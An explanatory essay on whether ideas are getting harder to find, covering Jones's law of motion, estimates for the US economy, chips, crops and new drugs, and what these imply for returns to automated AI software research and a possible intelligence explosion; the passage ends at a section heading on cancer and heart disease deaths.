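# Research productivity in chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy as a guide to returns on AI software research

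## What does it mean for ideas to get harder to find, and why does it matter for AI software?

Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort spent improving it. Economists who study long-run growth have estimated it for computer chips, crop yields, medicines and the economy as a whole, and they find it falling in nearly every case. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. If AI systems take over the rest of the research too, every improvement in AI software (the algorithms, data and methods that raise performance on a fixed stock of hardware) would add to the effort behind the next improvement. Progress might then speed up, or it might slow down because the remaining improvements are too hard to find.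 The outcome depends largely on how fast research productivity falls, which is why forecasters of AI progress use the economists' estimates.

Economists say that ideas are getting harder to find when each researcher contributes less to progress than researchers once did. The standard example is Moore's law, under which the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it took in the early 1970s. The pace of doubling is the same, so each researcher contributes less than 6% of what a researcher contributed then.

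### The law of motion

Economists usually write the relation between research and progress in a form that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as chip density or yield per acre. For a whole economy, it is total factor productivity (TFP), the output from a unit of labour and capital combined. E is research effort, which economists measure by counting researchers or by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. The constant θ sets the overall pace but does not affect whether progress speeds up or slows down, so most of the argument is about the two exponents.

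The exponent β is called the fishing-out parameter. A technology that is 1% better improves β% more slowly for the same effort, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. If β is 1, doubling the technology halves its growth rate unless more researchers join. If β is 0, ideas don't get harder to find, and if λ is also 1, a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth indefinitely. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model had this property, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to estimate the law.

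The exponent λ, the parallel-effort parameter, measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles annual progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff raises annual progress by only 41%, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for one another. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

Dividing both sides of the law by E gives research productivity: θ · A^(−β) · E^(λ−1). When λ is below 1, research productivity falls as the staff grows, even if no ideas have become harder to find, so a measured fall in productivity is not enough to estimate β. In the chip example, if λ is 0.5, an 18-fold increase in staff cuts productivity about 4.2-fold through crowding alone, and only the other 4.2-fold is due to fishing out.

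What forecasters mostly want is the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, which Bloom and colleagues call the returns to research effort. It has a convenient property. Suppose a technology grows at a constant rate g_A while effort grows at a constant rate g_E. The left side of the law is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. But A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β · g_A, and E^λ grows at the rate λ · g_E. The two can only cancel if

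λ · g_E = β · g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_E.

A technology that improves by 6% a year while research effort grows by 4% a year has an r of 1.5. When both rates are steady, r is also the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which is often an easier way to think about it.

This shortcut is popular largely because it needs only two average growth rates. Erdil and colleagues call it the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It can mislead when growth is not steady, especially if λ is small. It also gives only the ratio λ/β, not the separate exponents. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.67 and a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.33 both give 1.5, although the first pair describes a field that can absorb many more researchers at once.

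### When the software does the research

In most industries research effort comes from outside the technology. Better wheat does not add to the number of plant breeders. AI software would be different once AI systems did all the research on it. If an improvement lets an AI researcher run on half the computing power, the same data centre can hold twice as many of them. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts this as E = c · A, where c is the stock of computing hardware and A is the efficiency of the software. Substituting that into the law of motion gives

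growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β).

Everything now hangs on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r above 1, better software makes software grow faster. If λ is smaller, so that r is below 1, the growth rate sinks as the software improves. At exactly 1 the two forces cancel and growth stays exponential. (Readers who go on to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, should know that he uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β. His threshold is also 1, but the numbers are otherwise not comparable.)

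Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. A software intelligence explosion is Forethought's term for accelerating AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI software, with no additional hardware. The example starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The papers don't make AI researchers any smarter, but they reduce the computing power needed to run each one. The first two papers halve it, so after two months two researchers can run on the same hardware.

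What happens next depends on how much harder the second doubling is. Say it needs three times as many papers, six in all. Two researchers need three months for that. The third doubling needs 18 papers, which four researchers finish in four and a half months. The workforce keeps doubling and still falls behind. Now say that each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Two researchers write the three papers in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters of the time of the one before it. Carried on to a fourth doubling, the sums look like this:

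| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months | Papers needed, rising 1.5 times | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

The example has no crowding, so λ is 1, and under the law of motion each doubling takes 2^β times as much research as the one before. A factor of 3 means a β of about 1.58 and an r of about 0.63. A factor of 1.5 means a β of about 0.58 and an r of about 1.7. In the fast case, the software doubles nine times in under seven and a half months, a gain of more than 500-fold. The full infinite series of doubling times adds up to eight months, so the example, taken literally, implies that the software would be infinitely good at that point.

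Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes progress would actually become infinite, and takes the usual view to be that the model stops fitting before then. One reason is that a technology has an effective limit to how far it can improve, and r has to drop below 1 somewhere on the way there. Another is the time it takes to go once around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time. By the tenth doubling in the fast case, the AI researchers finish a whole generation of improvements in under five days, but the training run for a leading model can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Ord shows that if the loop has any minimum duration, growth can still be faster than exponential but can never become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain from each turn. An r above 1 therefore means that progress accelerates over some stretch, but it doesn't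 determine how long that stretch is.

When r is below 1, progress slows over time, but after full automation it might start out very fast. Forethought calculates that with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last. The software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Crowding makes both speed-ups and slowdowns milder. Each doubling of the software multiplies the doubling time by 2^(β−λ), and for a given r, a smaller λ brings this factor closer to 1. If λ were 0.5 in the toy example and r stayed at 1.7, each doubling would take 87% of the time of the last instead of 75%, and the eight months would become about fifteen. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on r, but how sharply it does so also depends on λ. A ratio of growth rates gives an estimate of r but not of λ, so it can't show on its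 own how sharp the change would be.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0, but the feedback dies out only if β is larger than λ, which is the same as r being below 1. The first therefore does not imply the second, though people often argue as if it did. Ideas get harder to find in both halves of the toy example. In the fast half, each doubling takes 50% more research than the last, but progress still accelerates because the workforce doubles in the meantime. Evidence that research productivity is falling in a field, however strong, is therefore not enough to tell whether r is above or below 1 there.

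Progress need not be slow when ideas get harder to find, even where humans do the research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the working-paper version of the chip study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) attribute continued exponential growth to large increases in research effort that offset falling productivity. On a steady path, the technology improves at r times the growth rate of effort. With an r of 0.5 and effort growing by 4% a year, it improves by 2% a year for as long as the research budget can sustain that growth in effort. The threshold of r = 1 matters only where the technology supplies its own researchers, which wheat does not.

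Fully automating AI research would not guarantee that progress accelerates, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) split the effect of better software on further progress into two loops. In one, existing achievements make new ones harder or easier. In the other, which they call the core feedback loop, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. Progress accelerates only if the combined strength of the loops exceeds 1. In the notation used here, they contribute 1 − β and λ, so the condition is that λ exceeds β.

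That result assumes that software which is 1% better yields 1% more research effort. This is sound if the improvement makes AI cheaper to run. If it makes AI more capable, the gain depends on how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth, and Chan and colleagues describe the assumption of proportionality as potentially questionable. If a 1% improvement added only 0.5% to effective effort, r would have to exceed 2 before progress accelerated. If it added 2%, perhaps because no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, an r above 0.5 would be enough.

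Epoch AI warns that its simple model counts only thinking as research effort, whereas AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If software progress does not greatly reduce the computing power those tests need, the model overstates the case for acceleration. The implications of any value of r for an intelligence explosion depend on assumptions like these, whether the value is borrowed from another field or estimated directly for AI software.

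### Why forecasters look at other industries

Researchers have tried to measure r directly for AI software, without relying on fields such as wheat, but the data are thin. The law of motion has three unknowns (θ, β and λ), so fitting it takes at least four observations of the technology's level, and more if the data are noisy. Among the software fields that Epoch AI examined, only computer chess had frequent measurements over time. These came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers log the gain from each update and the tests they run. Computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical solver each had only one estimated growth rate, which is too little to show whether the law fits.

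More observations would not solve every problem with these estimates. Erdil and colleagues report that in practice no measure of research effort may fit the data significantly better than assuming a λ of 0, which would mean that effort has no effect on progress. The usual proxy for effort in AI is the number of people who publish in a subfield, and the result depends on how the subfield is defined. Computing power also grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from bigger computers, which would bias r upwards. Given these problems, the wide ranges are unsurprising. For two of the three subfields of AI that Chan and colleagues cite, the 90% interval runs from below 1 to above 2. Better evidence probably exists inside the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research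 spending between people, data and computing.

Until that happens, a forecaster needs a starting estimate from elsewhere, to be revised after looking at the direct evidence. Statisticians call this estimate a prior, and the past cases it comes from a reference class. Chips, crops, medicines and national economies are natural candidates because economists have already compared research effort with results in each. The comparison for chips goes back to the early 1970s, while the image-recognition data behind one of the main AI estimates cover 2012 to 2022.

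The sectors studied are not a random sample of technologies, though, because they include only those where somebody could match a result to a research budget. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, which has a long data series, but they could not add up the research behind it, which was spread over electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. AI software might well have failed the same test, because its progress depends so much on the hardware it runs on.

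## What did economists find for the economy as a whole?

US research effort grew about 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, yet TFP grew more slowly at the end of that period than at the start. Bloom and colleagues estimate from this that β is a little over 3, which means r is about 0.3. They made the estimate to help settle a dispute over whether a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing indefinitely.

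### Romer's model and Jones's objection

In Romer's 1990 model, where β is 0 and λ is 1, doubling an economy's research staff doubles its growth rate, say from 3% to 6% a year, for as long as the economy keeps the larger staff. A government could therefore raise growth permanently by permanently subsidizing research.

In the mid-1990s, Charles Jones compared this prediction with the data. Research effort had risen enormously over the decades, but TFP growth had stayed roughly constant. Jones therefore added the fishing-out term to the law of motion, so that steady growth requires a growing number of researchers.

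In 1998 and 1999, Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young and others tried to preserve the assumption of constant research productivity with models in which a larger economy also has more products. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product keeps the same number of researchers and improves at the same pace. Total research effort then rises without raising growth, even though no single product has become harder to improve. This idea can be tested only product by product, so Bloom and colleagues went on to study chips, crops and medicines.

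They also considered the opposite extreme, in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from inventing new ones, such as steam power, electricity and gene editing. This is essentially the setting Romer used in 1990, and in this case the figures for the whole economy are the right test.

Romer conceded in a 2018 interview that Jones was right about the need for some kind of diminishing returns (quoted in Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*). He left open whether the cause was the difficulty of speeding up discovery by adding people (λ) or the fishing-out effect (β). Guzey and his co-authors doubt that anyone still believes that doubling research would double growth. Economists agree much less about the size of β than about its sign.

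### How Bloom and colleagues made the estimate

The economists measured research effort by dividing investment in intellectual property, from the US national accounts, by the average income of men with at least four years of college. They call the result the effective number of researchers.

Economists divide research spending by wages because wages rise as technology improves. If a country always employs 1,000 researchers, their work always improves its technology by 2% a year, and wages also grow by 2% a year, then research spending grows by 2% a year too. Dividing the growth rate of technology by spending would show research productivity falling, even though the same number of researchers still produced the same growth. Dividing spending by the wage first gives a constant 1,000 researchers. This method also counts a researcher who earns double the average wage as two people, which corrects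 for differences in talent as long as pay reflects talent.

To measure technological progress, they used TFP growth, with figures from the economist Robert Gordon for the 1930s and 1940s and from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for later decades. The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* recounts that TFP is based on an equation Robert Solow wrote down in the 1950s. The equation, called a production function, relates output to labour and capital. TFP growth is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital can't explain.

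Effort on this measure grew 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Research productivity fell by more than effort rose because TFP growth also fell, by a factor of about 1.8 (41 divided by 23).

With λ at 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls at β times the growth rate of A. In the summary table of their 2018 slides, Bloom and colleagues put the fall at 5.3% a year, slightly more than in their chart, and β at 3.4. These figures imply that TFP grew by about 1.56% a year, since 5.3 / 1.56 = 3.4. If research productivity instead fell by 5.1% a year and TFP grew by 1.65%, β would be 3.1 and r would be 0.32 instead of 0.29.

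With a β of 3.4, the same number of researchers improves technology only about a tenth as fast once it has doubled. If TFP started out growing at 1.56% a year and the number of researchers never increased, TFP would take around 180 years to double, compared with 44 years if growth stayed at 1.56%. Keeping growth constant would require doubling research effort every 13 years.

The shortcut of dividing TFP growth by research growth gives a slightly higher r of 0.36 (1.56 / 4.3). The results differ because growth wasn't steady. Bloom and colleagues' method attributes the slowdown in TFP growth to fishing out, while the shortcut leaves the slowdown out. Measuring research by headcount gives a similar r to measuring it by deflated spending. According to the same slides, TFP in the US private business sector grew by 1.2% a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.7% from 2003 to 2015, while research employment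 grew by 3.2% a year from 1981 to 2002 and by 2.1% from 2002 to 2014. The ratios are 0.38 and 0.33, though the periods don't quite match.

### What the choice of λ does

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 partly because economists have no agreed value for it. The choice matters a great deal for β and surprisingly little for r, at least until λ gets small. Over the whole period the growth rate of TFP shrank by about 0.8% a year (5.1 minus 4.3), while TFP itself grew by 1.56% a year and effort by 4.3%. The law of motion then requires that

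β · 1.56 = λ · 4.3 + 0.8.

Every row of this table meets that condition:

| λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 2.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, TFP grows by itself at a slowing rate, which is absurd. Yet that row matches the average growth rate and the slowdown exactly as well as the first row, so we can't tell from two series that mostly rise whether one drives the other.

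A proper statistical test would also use the ups and downs within the period. Measures of effort often fail such tests, as Erdil and colleagues warn. US TFP, one of their case studies, is especially awkward because it sometimes falls, which the plain law of motion does not allow. The case for the upper rows of the table therefore rests mostly on the prior belief that research causes progress. That belief is surely right, but it is consistent with a λ of either 0.25 or 1.

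Two meta-analyses by Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira, which pool the results of earlier studies, point to the lower half of the table. As Erdil and colleagues summarise them, the first, from 2018, found weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, and the second, from 2020, found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. In the notation used here, that suggests a fairly small β and a λ well below 1.

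Much of the apparently sharp conflict with a β of 3.4 comes from holding λ at 1. A λ of 0.25 attributes more of the fall in research productivity to crowding, so a β of 1.2 is enough to explain the rest. Studies in this literature also often measure ideas by counting patents. A 1% increase in patents need not be worth a 1% increase in TFP, so a β estimated from patents isn't directly comparable to one estimated from TFP.

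### Other countries

Ideas cross borders, so the effort behind American TFP includes research done abroad. Including that research would probably leave r near 0.3 for recent decades, because a combined count of American, European and Japanese researchers would grow at a broadly similar rate to the American count. Research employment in the fifteen countries that then made up the European Union grew by 3.7% a year from 1981 to 2002 and by 3.1% a year from 2002 to 2015, somewhat faster than in the United States. In Japan it grew by 3.3% a year in the first period and 0.5% a year in the second.

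The same calculation can be badly misleading for a single country. Japan's TFP was lower in 2009 than in 1990, as Guzey and colleagues point out, although its research workforce had grown for most of that time. Dividing the growth rates would therefore give a negative r. In Italy, TFP fell by 5% between 1970 and 2019, while real GDP per person doubled.

TFP in a country such as Japan or Italy can fall even while technology improves, because it depends on how well the country uses ideas from around the world. Bad regulation or capital stuck in failing firms can lower it. For most countries, then, comparing national TFP with national research is a poor way to tell whether ideas are getting harder to find. The American figures are less exposed to this problem because the United States has been close to the technological frontier for the whole period and has had less room to catch up or fall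 behind.

For China, economists disagree even about the output data. Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate that Chinese TFP grew by 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004, based on official GDP figures, and another that it hardly grew at all, based on a series with higher output in 1978 and therefore slower output growth afterwards. Any estimate of r for China would depend almost entirely on which of these an economist used.

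### Is TFP a measure of technology?

Guzey and colleagues use Japan and Italy as examples in a broader argument that economists should never use TFP to measure innovation. Their best American example is the period from 1973 to 1982, when US TFP fell by about 2%. During those years, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, average crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Taken literally, the fall in TFP would mean that the United States lost technology over the same period.

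Guzey and his co-authors anticipate the objection that this was a time of economic crisis, and that a bad decade matters less in an average over seventy years. They argue that if a slump can push TFP down while technology advances, a boom can push it up for reasons unrelated to technology. Italy's half-century without TFP growth also shows that such effects don't always average out.

Their other main complaint is that TFP misses free goods. Wikipedia is far larger and more widely used than the printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica* it replaced, but sales of the *Britannica* counted towards GDP and Wikipedia adds almost nothing. They ask the reader to imagine earning $200,000 a year and choosing between the whole salary without the internet and half of it with the internet. Anyone who would choose half the salary values the internet at $100,000 a year or more, and national accounts record very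 little of that value.

This objection is a serious one for recent decades. If the internet had doubled the value of everybody's income over thirty years, it would have added 2.3 percentage points a year to growth. True TFP growth would then have been 3% or more, which is faster than research employment grew, so r would be above 1 for the period. But that assumption is very generous. The thought experiment is about a well-paid economist or software engineer, and the essay was written by people who say they spend at least half of their waking hours online. Even a doubling would raise r only from 0.36 to 0.58 when spread over the whole period since the 1930s.

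Other corrections lower r instead. Erdil and colleagues note that some TFP growth may come from a better allocation of workers and capital, and that economists who count this separately find slower growth in ideas. The same happens if they credit more of the growth in output to schooling. In their slides, Bloom and colleagues list mismeasured growth among the ways they could be wrong, adding only that the error would have to be substantial.

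The measure of effort divides spending by wages, which corrects for talent only if pay tracks talent. Guzey and colleagues doubt that it does. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only 22% more than the average man with a four-year degree. If the research workforce grew by adding less able people at nearly the same pay, effective effort rose by less than 23-fold and r is higher than estimated.

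### Does the result depend on what counts as an idea?

Guzey and colleagues also argue that the finding follows from a definition. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises technology by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, the productivity of chip researchers rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 rather than falling 18-fold. The critics add that Bloom and colleagues use percentages for TFP and crop yields but absolute gains for life expectancy, even though all three have grown roughly in a straight line. By the critics' reading of the paper's data, US TFP has done so since 1950.

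In their reply, dated 8 September 2021 and printed with the essay, the economists concede that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentages because living standards have grown exponentially for more than a century, and they want to know what it takes to keep that going. They say linear growth strengthens their case, because if it takes exponentially more research to get even a straight line, exponential growth must be getting harder to achieve. They also ask whether anyone really believes that the effective number of researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 2005 as in 1975. The critics themselves call a constant number extremely unlikely, though they list four assumptions under which chip ideas would have become easier to find.

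For the economy as a whole, the economists have the stronger argument on this point. The law of motion covers both definitions. With λ at 1, a β of 0 means that each researcher always adds the same percentage, and a β of 1 means the same absolute amount. The estimate of β is above 3, far above both values. TFP roughly tripled over the period, so research productivity still fell about 13-fold when measured in absolute gains, compared with 41-fold in percentage gains. The objection is much stronger for chips, where the two definitions give opposite answers.

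The exact value of r does depend on the unit used to measure technology, however. Many growth models, including the one in Bloom and colleagues' slides, treat technology as multiplying labour alone. If capital earns a third of national income, technology measured this way grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP, and the same history gives an r of 0.45 instead of 0.3.

The printed reply does not address the objections to TFP, which are harder to answer. Guzey and his co-authors point out that studies of single products can't settle the question for the whole economy, because new industries keep appearing. That takes an economy-wide measure, and economists have none better than TFP. The critics conclude that nobody knows whether ideas are getting harder to find.

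### How much of the 0.3 survives

That conclusion goes too far, because only very large errors would change the basic result. For r to reach 1, technology would have to have improved 23-fold, as much as research effort rose. Measured TFP rose about threefold, so official statistics would have to have missed a further sevenfold improvement since the 1930s. Alternatively, effort would have to have risen only threefold, which is hard to reconcile with the growth of industrial and government research since then.

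Errors in both measures could add up. If technology improved twice as much as TFP did, and effort rose only half as much as the wage-adjusted figures did, the ratio of the growth rates would be about 0.75, which is more than double the headline number but still below 1.

So even the first digit of the estimate is uncertain. Values of r from 0.2 to 0.6 are all easy to defend, depending on λ, the unit of technology and how much innovation the national accounts miss. It is much safer to say that r has been below 1 for the American economy over the long run, but this still assumes that λ is well above 0 and that one law of motion held from the Depression to the smartphone era. This r is also an average over everything the economy produces, so some industries could have a much higher r.

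## What did economists find for chips, crops and medicines?

Research productivity fell for computer chips, for medicines and for three of the four crops that Bloom and colleagues studied, usually by 3% to 10% a year. For the fourth crop, cotton, it fell or rose depending on which research one counts. Figures for the whole economy can't provide these product-by-product tests.

Besides the price of light, the economists left out aircraft speed, the internal combustion engine, solar panel efficiency and the price of sequencing a human genome, because they couldn't measure the research in those fields. In most of the cases they kept, effort is again research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, and λ is again 1.

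### Computer chips

The measure of progress for chips is the number of transistors on a microprocessor, which grew by about 35% a year between 1971 and 2014 (a continuous rate, equivalent to doubling every two years, or 41% growth from one year to the next). Bloom and colleagues treated this growth as constant instead of measuring it each year, so research productivity in their series falls by the same factor as research effort rises. They report that effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years.

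The result depends on how well the economists measured research effort. They added up the research spending of Intel, Fairchild, National Semiconductor, Texas Instruments, Motorola and more than 25 other companies, using Compustat, a database of company accounts. Some of these companies also make other products, so the economists used patents to estimate how much of each company's research spending went to chips. If a company spent $500 million on research and a fifth of its patents were in the international patent class for semiconductors, they would count $100 million. This assumes that research spending per patent is about the same across a company's divisions.

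The data for the early 1970s need the most care because all later growth is measured against them. For example, if the data missed half of the chip research companies did in 1971, the true rise in effort would be ninefold instead of 18-fold.

Bloom and colleagues also counted chip research in several other ways. Research productivity fell eightfold when they used a narrower selection of research, or 11-fold after they adjusted for conglomerates. With a broader selection and the same adjustment, it fell 26-fold. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold fall, but that is a poor guide to the difficulty of chip research. Intel was only three years old in 1971, so much of the increase in its research came from its growth from a start-up into one of the largest companies in the industry.

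José Luis Ricón rechecked the company data in 2020 on his blog, Nintil, and found the selection odd. Intel dominates the total. The data include Broadcom and Analog Devices, though he doubted that either had ever made a chip that belonged on a chart of Moore's law, and he asked why they leave out AMD and Nvidia. He also wondered whether Intel, rather than the industry as a whole, had become worse at research. Between 1996 and 2015 Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold and AMD's only 2.4-fold, before adjusting for inflation. Yet from 2016 to 2020 AMD's processors became about six times as fast on a standard test of a single processor core, compared with 1.5 times for Intel's. Ricón conceded that AMD may have learned from Intel, which had been ahead until then. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also makes AMD's chips for it, so some of the research behind AMD's gains appears in TSMC's accounts.

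He then removed chip design from the data by keeping only TSMC, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, and the makers of chip-making equipment. Their combined effort rose 8.1-fold between 1995 and 2015. Ricón takes this to confirm the narrow estimate of eightfold, but that estimate covers 43 years and his covers only 20. His figure is equivalent to 10.5% a year, more than twice the narrow estimate's 4.8%. TSMC was also a young company in 1995, so its growth is open to the same objection as Intel's. Ricón's check is good evidence that effort rose a great deal on any selection of companies, but much weaker evidence about the rate.

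Another objection is that transistor counts leave out much of what chip researchers do. Matt Clancy discusses this in *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence* (2023), written for an OECD book on AI in science. Kressel, another contributor to the book, agrees that doubling the number of transistors has become harder, but points out that many researchers work on other improvements, such as lower energy use. If so, the calculation includes these researchers' effort but not their results, which makes the measured fall in research productivity too steep.

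Ricón argues the opposite, that a different measure would make the fall in research productivity steeper, because transistor counts have held up better than other measures of chip performance, such as the speed of a single core. He also regards energy use as a matter of design, yet research effort rose about eightfold even among companies that design no chips.

Bloom and colleagues' second series for chips helps settle this. It replaces the transistor count with TFP growth in the semiconductor industry, which should reflect any improvement that gives chipmakers more output from the same inputs. Research productivity then falls 11-fold (5.6% a year) with the broad selection of research and fivefold (3.2% a year) with the narrow one. With transistor counts, the falls are 18-fold and eightfold. They are smaller with TFP because TFP growth rose by a factor of about 1.6 in both comparisons, while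 transistor growth was assumed to be constant. Kressel's objection therefore has some force, but not enough to reverse the result.

Bloom and colleagues also raise the possibility that research on each kind of chip has grown much less than the total, because companies now make many more kinds. This would explain the whole result only if there were about 18 times as many separate lines of chip research as in 1971, with no useful exchange of ideas between them.

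### Crops

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in crops by the yield per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat on American farms. They say yields have roughly doubled since 1960. They put the growth rate at about 2% a year, either stable or declining slightly, although doubling over fifty-odd years requires only about 1.3% a year.

The economists defined research effort in two ways. The narrow definition includes public and private research to improve the plant itself: cross-breeding, genetic modification, better uptake of nutrients, and resistance to insects and herbicides. The broad definition adds research on crop protection, which mostly means developing better herbicides and pesticides.

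Between 1969 and 2010, research productivity for corn fell 52-fold under the narrow definition of research effort and 12-fold under the broad one. Effort rose 23-fold under the narrow definition and 5.3-fold under the broad one. Both calculations use the same yields, so the gap in productivity comes entirely from how fast each measure of effort grew.

Seed research grew 23-fold largely because there was little of it to begin with. If research on protecting corn had stayed constant after 1969, the two figures would imply that seed research was about 20% of the total in 1969 and about 85% in 2010. Even if companies had stopped all crop protection research by 2010, the share of seeds in 1969 could not have been more than 23%. The combined total grew much less than seed research because it included the older and slower-growing budget for crop protection.

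The broad definition seems to match farm yields better. Farmers get more from an acre partly because they have better herbicides and pesticides, and the narrow definition credits seed researchers with those gains. Some seed research also makes little sense on its own, since a herbicide-resistant soybean isn't especially useful without the herbicide. Both definitions leave out other things that affect yields, such as irrigation and the amount of fertiliser farmers use.

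Changes in yield growth explain the rest of the pattern. Dividing the fall in research productivity by the rise in effort shows that yield growth over the period slowed by a factor of 2.3 for corn and 1.9 for wheat, but rose by a quarter for soybeans and nearly tripled for cotton. Cotton is the only crop whose yield growth rose by more than research effort, and only under the broad definition. Effort by that definition rose 1.7-fold, so research productivity rose by 1.3% a year, compared with a fall of 3.4% a year under the narrow definition, by which effort rose 10.6-fold.

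The cotton result is weak evidence because harvests vary with the weather. Yield growth is noisy even when averaged over several years, and a few bad seasons near the start of the period could make later growth look impressive. The same caution applies to the steep falls for corn and wheat.

The dispute over units also affects crops, but less than it affects chips. Guzey and colleagues use Bloom and colleagues' data to show that yields of all four crops rose in roughly a straight line. In a simplified example from Clancy, American corn yields rose from about 100 bushels per acre in 1980 to about 150 in 2008, or roughly 1.5 bushels a year, so their growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1% a year. If the annual gain in bushels was also constant over the longer period, the productivity of corn research, measured in bushels, fell by the same factor as research effort rose. The fall would be 23-fold instead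 of 52-fold under the narrow definition, and 5.3-fold instead of 12-fold under the broad one.

Clancy's example uses a third, much wider measure of effort, all agricultural research in the United States, which he reports stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008. By that measure, about the same amount of research added as many bushels a year at the end of the period as at the beginning, although the percentage gain shrank. So whether corn research became less productive in absolute terms depends on whether one counts only the people working on corn or everyone working on agriculture.

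Because a wide measure of effort needs an equally wide measure of progress, Bloom and colleagues used agricultural TFP. A farmer who harvests more by using more fertiliser and machinery has raised yields but not necessarily TFP. The economists compared each year's research effort with TFP growth over the next five years, which allows some time for new ideas to reach farms. They measured effort in the United States from 1970. They also measured it worldwide from 1980, since American farmers can use ideas from anywhere.

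On their chart, the scale for both measures of effort stops at about a twofold increase, far below the 23-fold increase for corn seed. Research productivity therefore fell much less in agriculture as a whole than in corn seed, but it still fell, because progress slowed while effort did not shrink. Clancy reports that TFP-based studies of American agriculture also find a slowdown, and that a changing climate or more pests can't easily explain it.

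### New drugs

Bloom and colleagues studied medicine in two ways. In the simpler one, they measured progress by the number of new molecular entities that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each year. These are drugs with an active ingredient that the agency has not approved before. They measured effort using the American pharmaceutical industry trade association's survey of research spending.

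Between 1970 and 2015, effort rose 14.8-fold while research productivity fell 4.9-fold, or 3.5% a year. Annual approvals therefore roughly tripled.

This calculation counts all the drugs the FDA approves but leaves out some of the research behind them. The survey includes research that American companies do abroad and research that foreign companies do in the United States, but not research that foreign companies do abroad. If drugs from that missing research make up a growing share of approvals, research productivity has fallen faster than 3.5% a year.

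A bigger problem is that the count gives a cure for a common and deadly disease the same weight as a drug that is slightly better than its competitors. Bloom and colleagues note that usually only two or three of the new drugs become blockbusters, so a few drugs may account for most of the value. The figures overstate the fall in research productivity if the average new drug has become more useful since 1970, and understate it if the average new drug has become less useful.

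The chip figures measure progress as a percentage improvement on existing chips, whereas the drug figures count new drugs, however many are already on the market. Expressing approvals as a percentage of existing medicines would make the fall in research productivity steeper, because the number of medicines grows every year. This difference in measurement is presumably why Bloom and colleagues' summary gives a β for chips and crops but not for drugs.

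Research productivity in drugs fell by a factor of about 11 between 1970 and 2007. It then more than doubled by 2014, when it was still only around a fifth of its 1970 level.

Later work gives little reason to call this a full recovery. Clancy cites an essay by Scannell, in the same OECD book, which documents a dramatic fall in new drugs per dollar of research, and also a fall in the financial return on health research in general. The return is a useful check because it partly corrects for the quality of new drugs. A company can raise its approvals with drugs that few patients need, but it will earn little from them.

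A long decline and a recent improvement can both be real. Only tens of approvals are granted each year, so a few good years can change the ratio a lot but are weak evidence about the trend. Research productivity would have to rise another fivefold to return to its 1970 level.

### Deaths from cancer and heart disease

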